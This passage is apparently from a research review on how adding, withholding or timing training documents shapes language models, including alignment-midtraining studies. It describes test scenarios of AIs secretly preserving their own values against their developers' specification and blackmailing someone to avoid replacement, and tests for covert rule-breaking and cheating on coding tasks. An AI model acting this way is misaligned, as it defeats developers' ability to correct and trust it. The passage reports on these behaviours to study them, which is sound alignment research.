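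The argument fails for withholding documents, because $I-P_X$ leaves part of the withheld topic in the weights. Adding documents lets training correct the weights in more directions, and withholding them leaves fewer.

The proof requires that some set of weights fits every example and that the replayed text covers all the directions of the original text. Where general and topic documents conflict, their proportions also affect the result. In the earlier example, nine in ten documents gave the answer 2 and the rest gave 4, so training from scratch settled on 2.2. If topic documents are added until they make up half of each batch, the prediction settles on 3 instead. The model learns faster from this more concentrated mixture, but its prediction overshoots the 2.2 that training from scratch would produce.

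### Replay and timing in real language models

Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training in which developers add selected text. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) compared code mixed into general web text with code alone. They trained small models on 128 billion tokens. In one version, code made up 20 per cent of the text from 12.6 billion tokens onwards. In another, the text switched entirely to code at 83 billion. They then fine-tuned every model on Python and measured its loss.

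For models with 160 million parameters, the loss on Python was 2.13 with the mixture, 2.22 with code alone and 2.31 without any added code. On general web text, the losses were 5.08, 5.37 and 5.25, in the same order, so training on code alone led to a higher loss than adding no code. The code-only model learned Python less well than the model trained on the mixture, even though it had trained on about 45 billion tokens of code, twice as many. But its code came later, which may explain part of the difference.

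Liu and colleagues also varied when code was introduced and its share of the text. A share of 80 per cent worked best early in training, but when code was introduced at 105 billion tokens, 80 per cent did substantially worse than 10 per cent. Raising the share could not make up for starting late. In the linear model, order makes no difference if training runs long enough. With code added this late, at most 23 billion tokens of training remained, and the learning rate was probably much lower. This would limit the benefit of adding code, but does not explain why a larger share did worse than a smaller one.

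### Documents about AI, added early and late

Tice and colleagues inserted the same kind of document at different stages of training, which allows a direct comparison between early and late insertion. Each question in their test presents an AI system with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, the system is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' specification or secretly preserve its own values, which counts as misaligned. A language model wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and another 1,503 from a textbook.

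For each article question, the researchers generated thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations, including mock news reports, lectures and film summaries. In one set the AI chooses the aligned action, and in the other the misaligned one. No documents matched the textbook questions, so those questions test whether the effect generalises.

Some models received these documents throughout training, about 5.5 billion tokens in total, or 1 per cent of the text. Other models received about 500 million tokens, either in midtraining (roughly the last 10 per cent of training) or afterwards, in the extra billion-token stage with replay. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices. For the last column, the models had also gone through identical post-training on conversations and preferred answers, and received no system prompt (a standing instruction about how to behave).

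| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| Filtered from the start | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 |
| Aligned documents in midtraining | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Aligned documents in an extra stage | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 |
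| Misaligned documents in midtraining | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 |
| Misaligned documents in an extra stage | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 |

The extra stage took only about 240 steps, yet it cut misaligned choices on the article questions from 44.7 to 0.9 per cent. Weight decay would erase almost nothing in so few steps. The model trained only on natural text is an imperfect control because it did not receive an extra billion tokens. But the extra stages that used aligned and misaligned documents were otherwise identical, and the resulting models ended more than 70 points apart.

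Late insertion predicts the size of the effect less well. Before post-training, aligned documents lowered the rate whichever stage they were inserted in, but they lowered it more when inserted later. Misaligned documents raised the rate on article questions by 6 points when inserted throughout training and by 29 points when inserted in the extra stage. A researcher using the extra stage to predict the effect of the full run would have overestimated it almost fivefold. On the textbook questions, the same method would have predicted a rise of 28 points, but the full run produced almost none.

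After post-training, the aligned documents gave similar results whether they were inserted throughout training or in the extra stage, at 13.2 and 15.2 per cent. Misaligned documents, however, left the model less misaligned than the one trained only on natural text when they were inserted throughout training, and more misaligned when they were inserted late. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. They have no clear explanation for why the model with misaligned documents throughout became much less misaligned in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of such documents had not changed. Each model comes from a single run, so chance may also have contributed.

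### Why 31 and 9 per cent are not rival results

Filtering out text about AI from the start of training cut misaligned choices on the article questions from 45 to 31 per cent, and adding aligned documents throughout training cut them to 9 per cent. Both models started from random weights, so these figures can't show whether an existing checkpoint responds more to adding documents or to withholding them.

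The two models' results also measure different things. The filter aimed to remove nearly all discussion of AI, good and bad, including any page with a term such as "large language models", so the filtered model's result estimates how a model would choose after reading very little about AI. The model with aligned documents read all the natural text plus millions of examples of AI systems choosing well, so its result estimates the effect of making good examples much more common.

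Tice and colleagues did not run a filtered continuation, so we cannot compare its result with the 31 per cent to see how the two ways of removing text differ. The models with aligned documents do allow a comparison between early and late insertion, because they differ only in when the text was added and how much was added.

Filtering and adding documents can also work together. When aligned documents were included throughout training, models trained on filtered text made the misaligned choice on 4.2 per cent of article questions, compared with 9.2 per cent for those trained on unfiltered text. Filtering did not help when the aligned documents came in the extra stage: the rates were 2.8 per cent with filtering and 0.9 per cent without. With filtered text, the rate hardly depended on whether the documents came early or late, as the linear argument predicts, but both rates were so close to zero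 that they could not have differed much.

A low rate of misaligned choices also doesn't mean that a model has lost what it learned about misbehaving AI. The unfiltered model with the extra stage had already trained on all the natural text. The added documents may only have suppressed those choices, as further training suppressed the deleted rules in the grammar experiment.

### A test on a larger reasoning model

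OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) applied the same documents to a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 aligned documents (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of misaligned ones, while a third skipped this stage. They mixed in no replay. All three copies then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training that might hide the documents' effect.

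As expected, of the three models, the one with aligned documents did best on the original study's multiple-choice questions and the one with misaligned documents did worst, but the differences were smaller than before. The differences were even smaller on the textbook questions, which are less like the inserted documents.

The researchers also ran seven tests of behaviour in chat, including one for deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations. The model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored about the same on five of them. The aligned documents gave better results on a test of whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid replacement, while the misaligned documents gave better results on a test of concern for human well-being. Both models matched or beat the one trained without added documents on every chat test. OpenAI suggests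 that the documents may have worked by making alignment a more prominent subject, regardless of how the AI in them acted.

The three averages did not differ significantly in agentic tests, where models carry out tasks over several steps. These tests measured covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding problems. The models also scored similarly in science and programming, so differences in ability do not explain the results.

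The experiment includes no model trained on the documents from the start, so it does not show whether adding them late imitates that. It shows that results on questions close to the inserted text can be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that the effects of earlier insertion might last better through reinforcement learning.

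### Ten insertions in one training run

Tendencies like these are hard to measure, but insertion experiments on facts and skills can use simpler tests. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single training run, changing 3.7 billion of its 210 billion tokens, or 1.8 per cent. They compared the resulting model with OLMo-2-1B, an existing model trained in the same way without the changes. On 10,000 benchmark questions unrelated to the experiments, the altered model scored 55.15 per cent and the original 55.51, so the insertions barely affected its general ability.

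The added documents had clear effects on their intended subjects. Arithmetic word problems made up only 0.09 per cent of the training text, yet the model became much better at them and could solve some that needed more steps than any it had trained on. The invented facts took up only about 26 million tokens. Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies that had used separate runs, and all five gave similar results.

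The researchers also used a checkpoint to predict whether the experiments would interfere with one another. They trained copies of the original model from 210 billion tokens into its training, each for a few steps, with about 1 per cent of the text replaced by one experiment's data. They then measured the outcomes of all the experiments in each copy. To check the method, they inserted benchmark answers in the same way and found the expected links between tests. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a science test, raised the score on its harder version by 6.2 points.

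The ten experiments showed no significant interactions with one another. The method did not suit one of them, which tested whether the model could complete passages verbatim without having seen them verbatim. The successful replications are consistent with the prediction, but a full test would also need ten separate runs. Researchers can still use insertion to check for interactions by training for a few steps from a checkpoint before they start a long run.

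### Why a single copy is often not enough

A model may be unable to use what a document contains even if every word of it produces a strong gradient. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2025) tried to teach the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3 the contents of 265 articles and short books, which totaled 1.3 million tokens, less than a third of a single batch in *Deep Ignorance*. They tested the model on 4,609 multiple-choice questions without giving it the texts.

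The original model scored 39.49 per cent, compared with 38.15 per cent after continued pretraining on the texts with replay. Yang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on a narrow collection may have harmed the model's English, and that the model learns too little from one version of each fact. For example, a model that learns "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B.

They therefore used GPT-4 to expand the texts. For each text, GPT-4 listed the main people, things and ideas, then wrote about how pairs and groups of three were related in that text. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the length of the originals. Two passes through this collection, again with replay, raised the score to 56.22 per cent. Simple paraphrases helped much less as their number grew, and the researchers stopped generating them at 38 million tokens.

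The new documents add no facts from outside the texts, but they can state connections that a reader would otherwise have to infer. If one passage links A to B and another links B to C, a generated document may link A to C directly. Yang and colleagues model a learner that knows only the links it has read. After $t$ rounds of generation, its accuracy is roughly

$$\mathrm{Acc}(t)\approx s+C\Big(1-\sum_k\mu_k(1-a_k)^t\Big)$$

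Here $s$ is the share of links stated in the original texts, and $C$ reflects the further share that can be inferred from chains of stated links. A proportion $\mu_k$ of these inferred links has a chance $a_k$ of appearing in each round. The curve rises steeply at first, then roughly with the logarithm of $t$, and finally levels off. It fits the measured scores well up to 455 million tokens.

GPT-4 might have added knowledge of its own. To check this, the researchers had a weaker model from the Llama 3 family write 334 million tokens instead. The score was lower throughout but still grew at the same rate with the amount of text, so most of the improvement probably came from the original texts.

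More text doesn't always help. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an experiment with documents meant to suppress misaligned behaviour in a model with 120 billion parameters. Nine versions of the model were trained on between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens of these documents. The smallest amount had little effect, but above that the effect did not increase steadily with the amount of text. Researchers therefore need to test the number and variety of documents, because a null result may only mean that the inserted text taught the topic badly.

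### The advantage of coming last

Late documents have an advantage regardless of their content, because less training follows that could weaken their effect. Bordt and Pawelczyk found direct evidence of this when they added random noise to the model's input for selected training passages and later tested for traces of it. Noise added later in training left clearer traces. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which inserted documents about compassion after pretraining, similarly warns that the last documents may be the most salient.

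Recency and the high concentration of documents probably explain part of the overshoot in the AI experiments. One remedy is to continue training on ordinary text after adding the documents and measure the effect at several points. New facts fade fastest at first, so the effect that remains after longer training is a better estimate of the effect the documents would have had if they had been spread throughout training.

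Inserted tendencies can outlast some kinds of further training. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their post-trained models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the rates of misaligned choices stayed roughly the same. But fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sporting advice made all four main models misaligned in unrelated conversations, including the one trained on aligned documents throughout. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) likewise calls the evidence mixed on whether such effects survive post-training.

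### More of a topic is not the opposite of none

Most of these experiments measure what happens when a model reads more about a topic. They don't show what would have happened if it had read nothing about it, because the first documents on a topic usually teach more than later ones. If a model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, another document stating that answer produces a gradient of only 0.01 on the answer's logit. So even if extra documents have no effect, earlier ones may have shaped the model strongly.

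Training on documents that deny a claim does not recreate ignorance of it either, because the denials still mention the claim. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* also notes that models can learn synthetic documents imperfectly when they contain negations. Even a model that learned the denial perfectly would know something about the topic that a model trained from scratch on filtered data would not.

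Researchers can estimate the effect of having no documents at all only if the starting checkpoint lacks the topic. An existing checkpoint will lack invented facts and events that happened after its training text was collected. For an ordinary topic, researchers need a checkpoint trained from scratch on text filtered to remove that topic. They then train one copy with the topic documents and another without them, using the same number of steps, learning rate and replay. The two copies stand in for models trained from scratch with and without the topic.

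The second copy imitates a model trained from scratch better on some topics than on others. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained without viral proteins soon caught up on them, but the filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* did not readily learn the removed biology. Adding documents briefly could therefore teach a model less than full training would have, especially on a technical subject.

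One filtered checkpoint can be reused for many insertions, so it has to be trained only once. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could take the one trained without text about AI and train it on the natural text that was removed. If its misaligned choices rose from 31 per cent towards 45, a short run would have reproduced an effect that originally took two full training runs to measure.
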